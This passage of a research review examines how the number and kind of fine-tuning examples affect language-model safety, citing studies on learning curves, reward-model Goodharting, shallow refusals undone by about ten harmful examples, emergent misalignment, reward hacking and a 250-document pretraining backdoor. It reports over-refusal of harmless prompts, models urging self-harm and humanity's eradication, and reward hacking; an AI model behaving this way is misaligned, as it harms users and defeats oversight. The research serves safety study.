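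The flat start may have more to do with the number of training updates than with the amount of data. Guan and colleagues made two passes through every dataset and updated the model once per batch of up to 256 pairs. That comes to about two updates at 100 pairs and nearly 500 at 63,094. The researchers acknowledge that their experiment measures the effect of growing the dataset under a fixed recipe, and does not isolate the effect of the data. The same problem affects the refusal curve above. By the settings that Li and colleagues report, the model trained on 600 examples got about 150 updates and the model trained on 1,800 got about 450. A researcher could separate the two effects by making more passes through the smaller datasets, so that every model gets the same number of updates.

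With the original data, the attack success rate was still falling at the largest dataset size. It halved between 10,000 and 63,094 pairs. If that trend continued, each further halving would take roughly six times as much data, and reaching 1% would take nearly 30 million pairs. Yet about 5,400 filtered pairs brought the rate down to 0.3%, which is a single success on a test of about 313 prompts. The 30 million figure is a fair description of where one dataset was heading, but it is useless as an estimate of how much data the behaviour requires, because the same number of examples can have very different effects depending on what is in them.

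The model trained on the filtered pairs, which reached the 0.3%, also refused 69% of the harmless requests in XSTest, a standard test of over-refusal, compared with 48% before training. A curve of attack success alone would not show this increase. Most of the points are single training runs (only those for 100 and 200 pairs average three seeds), so small steps such as the one from 26.3% to 25.0% are only weak evidence of a change in behaviour.

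The training objective can change the curve even when the examples stay the same. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied how to keep a safe model safe when a customer fine-tunes it on data that is 10% harmful, by mixing in between 10 and 200 safety examples. When the model learned to reproduce the text of a refusal, as in ordinary supervised fine-tuning, 10 examples left 31.5% of its responses harmful, and it needed at least 100 to become about as safe as it did with the paper's preferred method. That method trains the model to match the original model's probabilities for every possible next token, which gives it far more information per example. With this method, 10 examples reduced the harmful rate to 4.6%, and between 20 and 200 examples it stayed at 3.5% to 3.9%. On 1,000 test prompts, those small differences could easily be chance. The original model was already safe, so this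 curve describes preserving a behaviour, which may take far fewer examples than creating one.

What to count as $n$ is not always obvious either. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) kept 4,000 safety examples fixed and found that adding more general examples reduced the safety gain.

### When the examples train a reward model

In RLHF, the effect of more comparisons also depends on how hard the developer optimises the language model against the reward model.

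Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied this using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold score. They used both reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept.

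Both scores rise at first, but after a certain point the gold score levels off and then falls while the proxy score keeps rising. The search selects answers with high proxy scores, including some whose proxy scores are too high, and a harder search finds more of these. Researchers call this over-optimisation, or Goodharting, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

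For best-of-$n$ sampling, a simple formula describes the change in the gold score:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

The distance $d$ measures how far optimisation has moved the answers from those of the starting model. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The coefficient $\alpha$ is the initial rate of improvement, and $\beta$ measures how fast the proxy's errors reduce it. The gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, with a gain of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. For example, if $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the peak is at $d = 5$, with a gain of 2.5. At $d = 10$ the gain is zero, though the proxy score may be higher than ever.

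More comparisons led to higher gold scores and less Goodharting, although $\alpha$ and $\beta$ changed less regularly with the amount of data than with the size of the proxy. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size predicted preferences barely better than chance. Above that threshold, they all improved with more data, and larger models improved more, but larger models didn't need much less data to reach the threshold. The figure of 2,000 comes from one experimental set-up, so it isn't a general minimum. Still, a developer who tested reward models trained on 500 and 1,000 comparisons could see no improvement between them when more data would have produced one.

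A recent successor, *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), derives one law that covers both data and optimisation. The law gives an upper limit on true reward for a given number of comparisons and a given amount of optimisation, and the paper proves that a method can get close to that limit. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, the law accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

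They compare the problem to using noisy comparisons to pick the best of many random numbers drawn from a bell curve. A simplified version shows how the number of comparisons and the amount of optimisation interact. If a perfect judge picks the best of 16 answers, its choice will be, on average, 1.77 standard deviations better than a typical answer. If the judge's scores have a correlation of only 0.5 with true quality, the gain halves to 0.88, about what a perfect judge would get by choosing from three answers. More comparisons improve the correlation, while more optimisation gives the judge more answers to choose from. In this version, more optimisation improves true quality by smaller and smaller amounts but never reduces it. For true quality to fall, the judge's errors have to be especially bad among the answers it rates highest, because those are the answers optimisation selects.

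The reward model's own score is a poor choice for the vertical axis of a learning curve, because it would improve with every round of optimisation, including the rounds that made the answers worse. A better choice is a measure not used in training, such as new human judgements.

### What a plateau leaves open

A plateau is decent evidence that more examples of the same kind, used in the same way on the same model, would do little to lower the measured failure rate. Recognising one can save a developer a lot of work. Liang and colleagues found that a quarter to a half of their jailbreak prompts generally worked about as well as the full set, though results fluctuated somewhat for one of the stronger attacks.

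A plateau as examples are added is weak evidence that the behaviour has reached its limit. In the sweep by Li and colleagues, over-refusal stayed between 11% and 13% however many harmful prompts they added. They then added 1,200 harmless prompts that looked dangerous, paired with helpful answers, to the 1,200 safety examples. Over-refusal dropped from 12.0% to 1.4%, so the earlier plateau had come from the kind of example they were adding. The unsafe rate rose from 0.85% to 1.10%, a difference of five responses.

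A good score at the plateau can also depend on a shortcut. Liang and colleagues studied mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks. After ordinary fine-tuning of all its parameters, one model gave harmless responses to at least 99% of attacks of each of three kinds. The researchers suspected that it had learned to steer attacks away from the unsafe sub-networks without fixing them. To test this, they made the model process each attack with the sub-networks it had used before fine-tuning, and the harmless rate dropped to between 54% and 61%. With their own method, which retrains the sub-networks most involved in successful attacks, the rate in the same test was 94% to 96%.

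The developer with 1,000 examples and 500 clean responses has tested only one training set size. Training a second model on 500 examples would add another, but if that model also had no failures, the results would look like a plateau even if the second 500 examples had cut the failure rate from 0.2% to 0.02%. A model that fails 0.2% of the time has a better than one-in-three chance of showing no failures on 500 prompts. So the rival's extra 9,000 examples may have reduced failures a lot or not at all.

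## Why can a few examples change a model so much?

The learning curves above mostly took hundreds or thousands of examples to level off, but in other experiments a few dozen examples, or even one, changed a model's behaviour. The usual explanation is that the model could already behave in the new way, and the examples only made it do so more often. This explanation fits much of the evidence, and it also means that a behaviour brought out by a few examples may be lost after just as few.

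### LIMA's thousand examples

Much of the case for small datasets comes from "LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment". Zhou and colleagues took a 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMa with no previous fine-tuning and trained it on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without preference training. They picked 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and wrote the other 250 themselves or adapted them from an existing collection of tasks. The prompts were varied, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant.

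Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 test prompts with those of other models. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA also did better than the same LLaMa model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

Zhou and colleagues took this as strong support for what they call the superficial alignment hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model gains nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, the first stage of training, and fine-tuning mainly teaches it which format and style to use with people. If that is right, fine-tuning has little left to teach, and a small dataset should be enough.

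To find out what made the dataset work, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on several alternatives and had ChatGPT grade the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. With 2,000 examples each, varied questions from Stack Exchange gave better results than wikiHow, where every prompt is a "how to" question. Filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality added about half a point to the score, but using 16 times as much filtered data brought no improvement.

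The first comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of variety, because the two sites also differ in other ways, as the researchers acknowledge. The result on quantity is also limited, because all the extra examples came from one source and helpfulness grades can fail to reflect real gains, such as the steady rise in accuracy that Raghavendra and colleagues measured.

None of LIMA's 1,000 fine-tuning examples was a conversation with several turns, and in 6 of 10 test conversations the model stopped following the prompt within three exchanges. When the researchers added 30 conversations and trained again, failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. The model had probably already learned how conversation works from the many conversations in its pretraining data, and the 30 examples made it more likely to use that ability.

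### Thirteen examples of refusal

There is much less evidence on safety, with 13 training examples of refusal and 30 sensitive test prompts. LIMA responded safely to 24 of the 30 prompts, including 6 of the 10 malicious ones. The 95% intervals for its rate of safe responses are wide, running from roughly 61% to 92% on sensitive prompts overall and from 26% to 88% on malicious ones.

These intervals suggest that LIMA probably handles most sensitive prompts of this kind safely. They rule out the claim that it "almost never fails", because even the top of the first interval leaves a failure rate of about 8%. They can't show how much the 13 examples contributed, since there is no result for the same model trained on only the other 987.

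LIMA was more likely to give an unsafe answer when a prompt's malicious intent was implicit. It refused to give out a celebrity's address, but suggested a medicine when a prompt described a plan to drug a neighbour's noisy dog. Thirteen examples may be enough to teach a model what a refusal looks like, but not to teach it reliably which requests to refuse.

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) made the comparison that LIMA lacks by adding between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general ones. They fine-tuned LLaMA and Falcon models on each mixture. With no safety examples, 44 of the first 50 answers to malicious instructions were unsafe. Average harmfulness began to fall with only 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 reduced it substantially. They conclude that a few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the data, can make a model much safer without hurting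 its scores on standard benchmarks.

In a different test, however, the model trained with 2,000 safety examples refused more than half of 50 harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" It had apparently learned to refuse partly in reaction to alarming words. More examples of refusal would only strengthen that tendency. A better remedy is to add harmless look-alikes to the training data, as Li and colleagues did.

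Bianchi and colleagues also asked the models for their opinions. Even the model trained without safety examples tended to disagree when asked if it believed a hateful claim, yet it would argue for the same claim when told to. So the model could already produce the disapproving answer, and the safety examples changed when it did so. The effect depended on wording. Safety examples phrased as questions ("How do I break into a house?") reduced unsafe answers to instructions less than examples phrased as instructions did.

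### One example to restore, ten to undo

The smallest successful dataset so far has one example. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 100 harmful examples to damage their existing safety training, and then trained them for ten passes on a single refusal. The refusal was two short sentences long and responded to a question about how to bypass system security checks. The table gives the share of 330 harmful requests that each model complied with.

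| Model | Original | After 100 harmful examples | After one refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

One refusal was still enough when the researchers used 1,000 harmful examples instead of 100. GPT-4.1 also recovered fully, though with ten examples, the minimum OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts.

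Zhang and colleagues explain this by comparing gradients, the directions in which examples push the model's parameters during training. The gradient for a general refusal overlapped heavily with the average gradient for the whole pool of 256 refusals, so the other 255 would have pushed the model mostly the same way. The researchers could also restore safety by moving the parameters along only about 20 directions.

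"One example" understates what went into this result, because an algorithm selected the example from the pool to bring the damaged model as close as possible to the original safe model. The choice of example mattered. On a damaged Llama-2 model, general refusals reduced the compliance rate from 95.2% to between 0.0% and 0.3%, while a refusal to write malware reduced it only to 16.4%. All three models in the table also ended up below their original compliance rates, which suggests that the example may have pushed them towards refusing in general. The paper's main measures of usefulness, such as mathematics and database queries, would probably not reveal extra refusals of harmless requests that look dangerous.

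More importantly, restoring a behaviour is different from teaching a new one. The developers of these models had already trained them to refuse, and the harmful examples evidently suppressed that training without erasing it. Mistral's result shows the limit of this kind of repair. Its original safety training was weak, and it still complied with about one harmful request in six after the repair. Bianchi and colleagues started with models that had no safety training and needed hundreds of examples. A developer starting from a pretrained model should expect to need a similar number.

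A few examples can also undo what a model has already learned. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found that about ten harmful examples undid much of the safety training of two leading models from 2023, even though the developers had used thousands or even millions of examples to make them safe. The share of test requests that drew a response with the worst harmfulness score rose from 1.8% to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 50.0% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. The test covered 11 categories of harm and shared no requests with the training data, so the models had not just memorised ten bad answers. The effect can spread further, as in emergent misalignment, where narrow bad examples produce broad bad behaviour.

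Harmless data also weakened the safety training, though less. Zhang and colleagues later saw the same effect in newer models. After fine-tuning on ordinary dialogue summaries, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 30.9% of harmful requests, up from 1.5%. GPT-4.1's compliance rate rose from 0.0% to 12.4% after training on database queries.

### The first few words of an answer

A year later, several of the same researchers offered an explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025). They argue that safety training may alter mainly the first few tokens of an answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its responses to 96.1% of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". At each position in a harmful answer, the researchers compared the model's token probabilities with those of the version without safety training. The probabilities differed a lot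 over the first few tokens and much less after that.

A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a harmful answer is a product:

$$P(\text{harmful answer}) = P(\text{harmful opening}) \times P(\text{harmful rest} \mid \text{harmful opening})$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that before safety training a model opens its reply to a harmful request without refusing 70% of the time, and then gives harmful content in 90% of those cases. It would give harmful content 63% of the time overall. Training could reduce the first figure to 0.1% and leave the second at 90%. The model would then give harmful content 0.09% of the time and look very safe in an ordinary test. But if anything led it past the opening without a refusal, it would still give harmful content 90% of the time.

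An opening refusal can have such a large effect because pretraining has already taught the model how refusals continue. When Qi and colleagues started the Llama-2 base model's answers with "I cannot", the share of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to 16.4%. With "I apologize, but I cannot", it fell to 2.1%. Safety training can therefore get most of its effect by making a few opening words more likely, and fine-tuning can reverse that with only a small change to the model.

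Ordinary training data does little to teach the model anything deeper. People who write example refusals don't start with half a harmful answer and then switch to refusing. In reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces a bad opening, so it is rarely penalized for what would follow one.

Qi and colleagues tested both parts of this explanation. They first fine-tuned the model on ordinary instructions and 256 examples in which an answer starts to go wrong and then turns into a refusal. When an answer had already begun badly, the original model continued harmfully in 42% to 57% of cases, and the new one in 3% to 5%. Against another kind of attack, the harmful rate only halved, and the new model remained vulnerable to harmful fine-tuning. The second experiment used a training objective that strongly limits how much fine-tuning can change the first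 five tokens of an answer. Harmful fine-tuning then raised the harmful rate only to 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under the standard objective. This second result is the best evidence that the opening words matter so much, because limiting changes to them preserved most of the model's safe behaviour.

Later work has mostly supported this account and added to it. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) traces the problem to weak training signals at later positions. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that these signals are weak because the rest of a refusal is easy to predict once it has begun, which leaves the model little to learn from the later words. It also argues that the same weakness can appear in the middle of an answer.

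*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that, throughout a long answer, a model's internal activity contains a clear signal of whether the content is harmful, and that this signal becomes easy to read at the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn. The model may therefore recognise harmful content long after its training has stopped making it act on that recognition. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety training as shallow, but its method has the model assess a request before deciding how to answer, which spreads the effect of training across the assessment. So shallowness seems to come from how developers usually train models, and may be avoidable.

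### Choosing among behaviours the model already has

All these results fit the idea that fine-tuning selects among behaviours the model already has. Pretraining on web text gives a model many ways to continue a prompt, including helpful answers, refusals, insults and instructions for crimes. Fine-tuning makes some of these more likely and others less likely. Selecting a behaviour takes far less information than building one, so a few examples can be enough, and a few different examples can select a different behaviour.

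If this is right, fine-tuning should have much more trouble teaching a model something it didn't learn in pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with knowledge. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data without documents about hazardous areas of biology, then fine-tuned them on the missing material. The models still resisted learning it after 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, whereas a few hundred steps or fewer usually undo safeguards added after pretraining. The models' other abilities showed no decline.

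This is good evidence for the mechanism when it comes to facts. Conduct is harder to test this way, because a developer can't easily remove every example of obedience or rudeness from the web. The filtered models could also use the missing information when a prompt supplied it, so filtering had removed knowledge without making them unwilling to help.

The superficial alignment hypothesis makes a broader claim, and its key terms, such as "knowledge" and "format", are vague. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, restate it in terms of program length. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with parameters $\theta$, they define

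$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \text{length of the shortest program that uses the model and scores at least } \delta$$

The program may contain a prompt, training examples or parameter changes, and its length is measured in bits. The hypothesis is then that, for many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program, a short one is enough if it can use a pretrained model.

On several tasks the programs were very short. The pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of a set of school mathematics problems, but a program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, brought the 32-billion-parameter Olmo3 model to 72.2%. Raghavendra and colleagues found that accuracy keeps rising with more data, but this is compatible with the definition, because a short program may reach a good score even when the best score requires a much longer one.

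The difference was very large for SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, which reached its best mathematics score only with a program of about 50 billion bits. At 16 bits per parameter, that is roughly the size of the whole model, so the program could have contained a new set of parameters, and it is hard to call this selection. The figures are upper limits, since nobody can prove that a shorter program doesn't exist, but they suggest that the mechanism explains good performance better than near-perfect performance.

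That matters for safety, where the interesting claims are often about near-perfect performance. A very short program might be enough to refuse 80% of harmful requests, while refusing 99.99% might take a very long one. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested mathematics, translation and instruction following, but not refusals. They also counted only the length of the final program, not the data used to find it, so a short program doesn't prove that a small dataset would have been enough.

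Other reviews reach similar conclusions. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites findings that fine-tuning mostly changes stylistic words, and that forcing new facts into a model at this stage makes it fabricate more. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that the evidence fits the hypothesis in selected models but does not show that fine-tuning affects only style.

### How firmly a behaviour is held

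If a model needs only a few examples to learn a behaviour, that shows the behaviour was easy to reach from where the model started, but not how easy it is to remove. In the terms of the 2026 restatement, how hard a behaviour is to reach is the length of the shortest change that produces it, and how hard it is to remove is the length of the shortest change that removes it. The two lengths can be very different, and the second depends on the finished model.

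One might expect a larger training set to make a behaviour firmer. A simple calculation shows why it may not. Let $z$ be the log-odds of refusing a request, so the model refuses with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Let $p$ be the probability that the model refuses a request, and let $z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ be the log-odds of refusal. Supervised fine-tuning on a refusal increases $\ln p$, whose slope with respect to $z$ is $1 - p$. When the model already refuses almost every time, this slope is close to zero, so another refusal changes almost nothing. Fine-tuning on an example of compliance increases $\ln(1 - p)$, whose slope is $-p$. For the same model this is close to $-1$, so the example pushes $z$ down much more strongly than another refusal would push it up.

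Suppose the model starts at even odds of refusing and each example moves $z$ by exactly the slope. After 1,000 refusals, $z$ is about 6.9 and the model refuses 99.9% of the time. Eight examples of compliance then bring it back to even odds. After 10,000 refusals, $z$ is about 9.2 and it takes ten examples of compliance, so the extra 9,000 refusals raise the number needed by only two.

A real model has billions of parameters, and its response to one prompt affects its response to others, so these figures don't estimate how many examples would undo its training. But the imbalance appears in practice. Qi and colleagues found that the gradients during harmful fine-tuning were much larger at the first few tokens, where a safety-trained model assigns very little probability to a harmful opening.

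In some experiments, models trained on more safety data even lost their safety faster. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, trained two small models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safe examples began with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining. Ji and colleagues' explanation is that the pretraining data is so much larger than any fine-tuning set that further training tends to pull the model back towards its pretrained behaviour. Their proof relies on an assumption about how the data is distributed, and they have not tested the effect across the full training of a large model. Their results are still a good reason not to treat the size of a safety dataset as a measure of how durable the safety training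 is. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), a review of this and related work, describes deeper safety training as an open problem.

How much it matters that a behaviour is weakly learned depends on what happens to the model next. If the developer with 1,000 examples keeps control of the parameters and never trains the model again, fine-tuning can't undo the model's refusals, although unusual prompts may still get around them. If a hospital fine-tunes the model on its own discharge notes, the result is a different model, and the 500 clean responses don't show how it behaves. The developer could prepare for this by fine-tuning several copies on harmless data like its customers' data and repeating the refusal test during training. The rival with 10,000 examples would need to do the same.

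## Why does the same number of examples have different effects?

In one of the learning curves above, training on about 5,400 filtered preference pairs stopped far more attacks than training on 63,000 unfiltered pairs. Such differences are common because what a model learns from an example depends on how many rules would explain it and on the other examples in the dataset.

### Rules that agree on every example

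Suppose that all of the developer's 1,000 training examples are refusals of harmful requests, and that every request happens to contain an alarming word such as "kill" or "steal". A model could fit them all by refusing harmful requests (rule $H$) or by refusing requests that contain alarming words (rule $W$). The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the examples favour one rule over the other:

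$$\frac{P(\text{answers}\mid H)}{P(\text{answers}\mid W)} = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(y_i\mid x_i,H)}{P(y_i\mid x_i,W)}$$

Here $x_i$ is a prompt, $y_i$ is its answer in the training data, and the right-hand side is a product with one factor for each of the $n$ examples. If both rules make a refusal 99% likely on each of these prompts, every factor is 0.99/0.99, or 1, so the product is 1 whether there are 100 examples or 100,000.

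A helpful answer to a question about how to kill a frozen computer program is 99% likely under rule $H$ and 1% likely under rule $W$, so adding this one example multiplies the odds of $H$ over $W$ by 99. Adding a refusal of a harmful request in mild words, such as one about quietly reading a neighbour's email, has the same effect. Even if the model's initial odds are 1,000 to 1 in favour of $W$, perhaps because words are easier to detect than harm, two such examples shift them to about 10 to 1 in favour of $H$.

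In real training, a model may learn a mixture of two rules instead of just one, so two contrast cases will rarely be enough. The experiment that cut over-refusal from 12.0% to 1.4%, for example, used 1,200 harmless look-alikes. But if two rules fit every training example equally well, which one the model learns depends on its pretraining and the training method, not on the examples.

A larger dataset helps if its source contains contrast cases. If one request in 1,000 is a contrast case, a random sample of 100 has about a 10% chance of including at least one, while a sample of 100,000 will include about 100. A dataset written to a single pattern may include none, however large it is.

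In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on 1,000 examples of good advice about keeping or sharing data, in settings such as research and open-source software. On questions about sensitive data, such as the personal data of an app's users, the share of misaligned answers rose from at most 2.4% to between 12% and 31%, depending on the model. The training examples fit both "recommend sharing when it is appropriate" and the broader rule "recommend sharing", and the models had partly learned the broader rule.

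Mixing in 500 to 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably fix the problem, but 50 good answers to the sensitive questions brought the rate back to about where it started. Those 50 answers came from the same generated collection as the test questions, which probably made them unusually effective. A developer would also have to know about the problem before writing such answers.

### Examples that work only in a mixture

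Contrast cases can also teach a model something the developer didn't want. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found training examples that had no visible effect alone but a large effect when mixed with harmless examples.

Their main experiment builds on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output has nothing to do with the trait. The researchers told a small model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only answers that were lists of whole numbers, so the data contained no German. Then they fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on 5,000 of these trait examples and asked it ordinary questions, such as a request for a short story. The copy never answered in German, even when the prompt mentioned Michael.

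The researchers then added 100,000 contrast examples, which were number lists that the same model had written for other users without the instruction about German. After training on the mixture, the new model answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned someone else or nobody.

| Training data for Qwen3-8B | German answers to "Michael" |
|---|---|
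| 5,000 trait examples | 0% |
| The same 5,000, with as many training updates as the largest mixture | 0% |
| 100,000 trait examples | at most 4% |
| 5,000 trait examples and 100,000 contrast examples | 72% |

The controls in the middle two rows rule out longer training and a larger number of trait examples as explanations. No German appeared in any of nine settings where the researchers removed names from all the examples, so the name was also essential. Replacing all the contrast examples with general instructions and answers also reduced the rate to zero. The exact percentages are less certain, because each run's rate comes from 50 answers, and the average for a different mixture fell from 58.7% to 36.7% when the researchers repeated it with new data.

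Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression. In the trait examples, the number task and the name always occur together, so the model could associate German with either. Let $\beta_{\text{task}}$ and $\beta_{\text{name}}$ be the weights it gives them. With $n_p$ trait examples and $n_c$ contrast examples, the regression chooses the weights that minimise

$$n_p(1-\beta_{\text{task}}-\beta_{\text{name}})^2 + (a+q\,n_c)\,\beta_{\text{task}}^2 + c\,\beta_{\text{name}}^2$$

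The first term is the error on the trait examples. The constants $a$ and $c$ are penalties that keep the model close to its original behaviour. The researchers assume that $a$ is much smaller than $c$, because the task is a much larger feature of the prompt than a single name, so a smaller change in its weight is enough. Contrast examples contain the task without the trait, so they add to the penalty on $\beta_{\text{task}}$, and $q$ measures from 0 to 1 how closely their task matches. An ordinary conversation includes the name but not the task, so only $\beta_{\text{name}}$ has any effect there. Its value is

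$$\beta_{\text{name}} = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a+q\,n_c)}$$

With the paper's illustrative values, $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, the weight is 0.03 for either 5,000 or 100,000 trait examples alone. Adding 100,000 closely matched contrast examples to the 5,000 trait examples raises it to 0.76. If the added examples are unrelated ($q = 0$), the weight stays at 0.03.

The formula describes the pattern well, but the researchers chose its constants for illustration, and it doesn't account for one important result. Another small model, Gemma-3-4b-it, began answering Michael in German without any contrast examples once it had about 50,000 trait examples, and did so every time with 200,000. Enough trait examples can therefore sometimes make up for missing contrast, but the regression doesn't explain why.

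The effect also appears without subliminal learning. Clarke and colleagues used bird names from an 1838 book, following earlier work in which such names led a model to adopt a general nineteenth-century persona. They trained Qwen3-8B on 600 examples in which Michael asks for a bird species and gets a name no longer in use. The persona appeared in 8.1% of the model's answers to Michael's questions on other subjects. After the researchers added 20,000 examples in which James or Alice gets a name still in use, it appeared in 71.9%.

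That figure is probably too high, because the language model that judged the answers was lenient. When a researcher checked 220 answers that it had judged positive in similar runs with Gemma, only 55.5% showed a coherent persona. The example counts also overstate how varied the data was, because every request in the Qwen3-8B runs used the same wording, and the book supplied 208 obsolete names and 168 current ones. The 600 examples therefore contained at most 208 distinct examples, and the 20,000 contained at most 336.

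An experiment more relevant to safety used examples of reward hacking, in which a model satisfies a grading rule without doing the task properly. Each prompt included an instruction asking for this behaviour. After training on 970 of these examples, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions when the prompt included that instruction. When only about a fifth of the 970 examples showed reward hacking and the rest were ordinary answers under an ordinary instruction, the rate was 15.7%. Every run had the same number of updates, so longer training can't explain the difference.

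All the language models in these experiments were small, and the researchers built the datasets to produce the effect. Even so, a developer who tests a suspicious batch of examples by training on it alone could wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is the spread of bad behaviour from narrow training examples. In the original 2025 experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure code. In answers to questions unrelated to programming, the model then told users to electrocute themselves and argued for eradicating humanity, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026).

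*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, reports that the effect did not appear in control experiments that used secure code, or insecure code that the prompts presented as educational. This fits the argument about rules. A helpful assistant would write insecure code for a lesson, so the educational examples don't favour a malicious assistant over a helpful one. Researchers still disagree about whether models learn something like a malicious character.

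Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, give the best evidence on how many bad examples it takes to misalign a model. They fine-tuned OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to a broad set of questions were misaligned. They estimated each example's influence, meaning how strongly it pushed the model towards such answers. Then they removed different parts of the data and retrained the model 12 times on each version.

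Removing a random 20% of the examples made almost no difference to the misalignment rate. Removing the most influential 20% lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%, even though every example removed was bad advice. The differences were larger in small datasets. One selection of 5% of the data (295 examples) produced a rate of about 60%, and another produced only about 20%. Even a random 5% produced slightly more misalignment than the full set.

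A single pass over 59 examples, or 1% of the data, caused little misalignment, but it included only about four updates of 16 examples each. When the researchers repeated the 59 most influential examples to match the number of updates in full training, most of the misalignment returned. The 59 least influential examples caused almost no misalignment even when repeated. The model also learned the narrow task of giving bad career advice less well from them, so part of the difference comes from how strongly it learned that task.

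*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that, in most of its experiments, broad misalignment increased as the model's error on the training data fell. So, as with the learning curves, the amount of training matters as well as the number of examples.

The format of the examples also matters. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote datasets such as bad medical advice as programming exercises with the same content, and rewrote insecure code as advice. Changing only the format cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. They also found that misalignment was worst on prompts that the original model represented internally in much the same way as the training prompts.

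In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) varied subject and task separately. They built 12 training sets of 4,100 examples each, one for every combination of three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). Misalignment spread more easily to a new subject than to a new task. A model trained to tutor badly in one subject tended to tutor badly in the others, but was less affected when asked for a summary. Adding a second task to a dataset of single questions may therefore increase its variety more than adding a tenth subject.

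Even the length of the answers can change the result. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a model on risky financial advice and then on safe advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to realign it, and it stayed aligned when they trained it on risky advice again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again. Every example in the original safe dataset had fit both "give safe advice" and "give long answers".

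Percentages from different studies of emergent misalignment are hard to compare. Domingues and colleagues point out that a measured rate depends on the questions, the judge and the cut-off for calling an answer misaligned. They also found that models with nearly the same overall rate could misbehave in quite different ways. The comparisons above are more reliable because each uses results from a single study.

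### Does the number matter, or the share?

A small number of bad examples can change a model's behaviour even when the dataset is very large. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) tested this for pretraining, with models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and datasets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers planted documents meant to make the model produce gibberish after a particular phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every model size, while 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens, according to Anthropic, which took part in the study.

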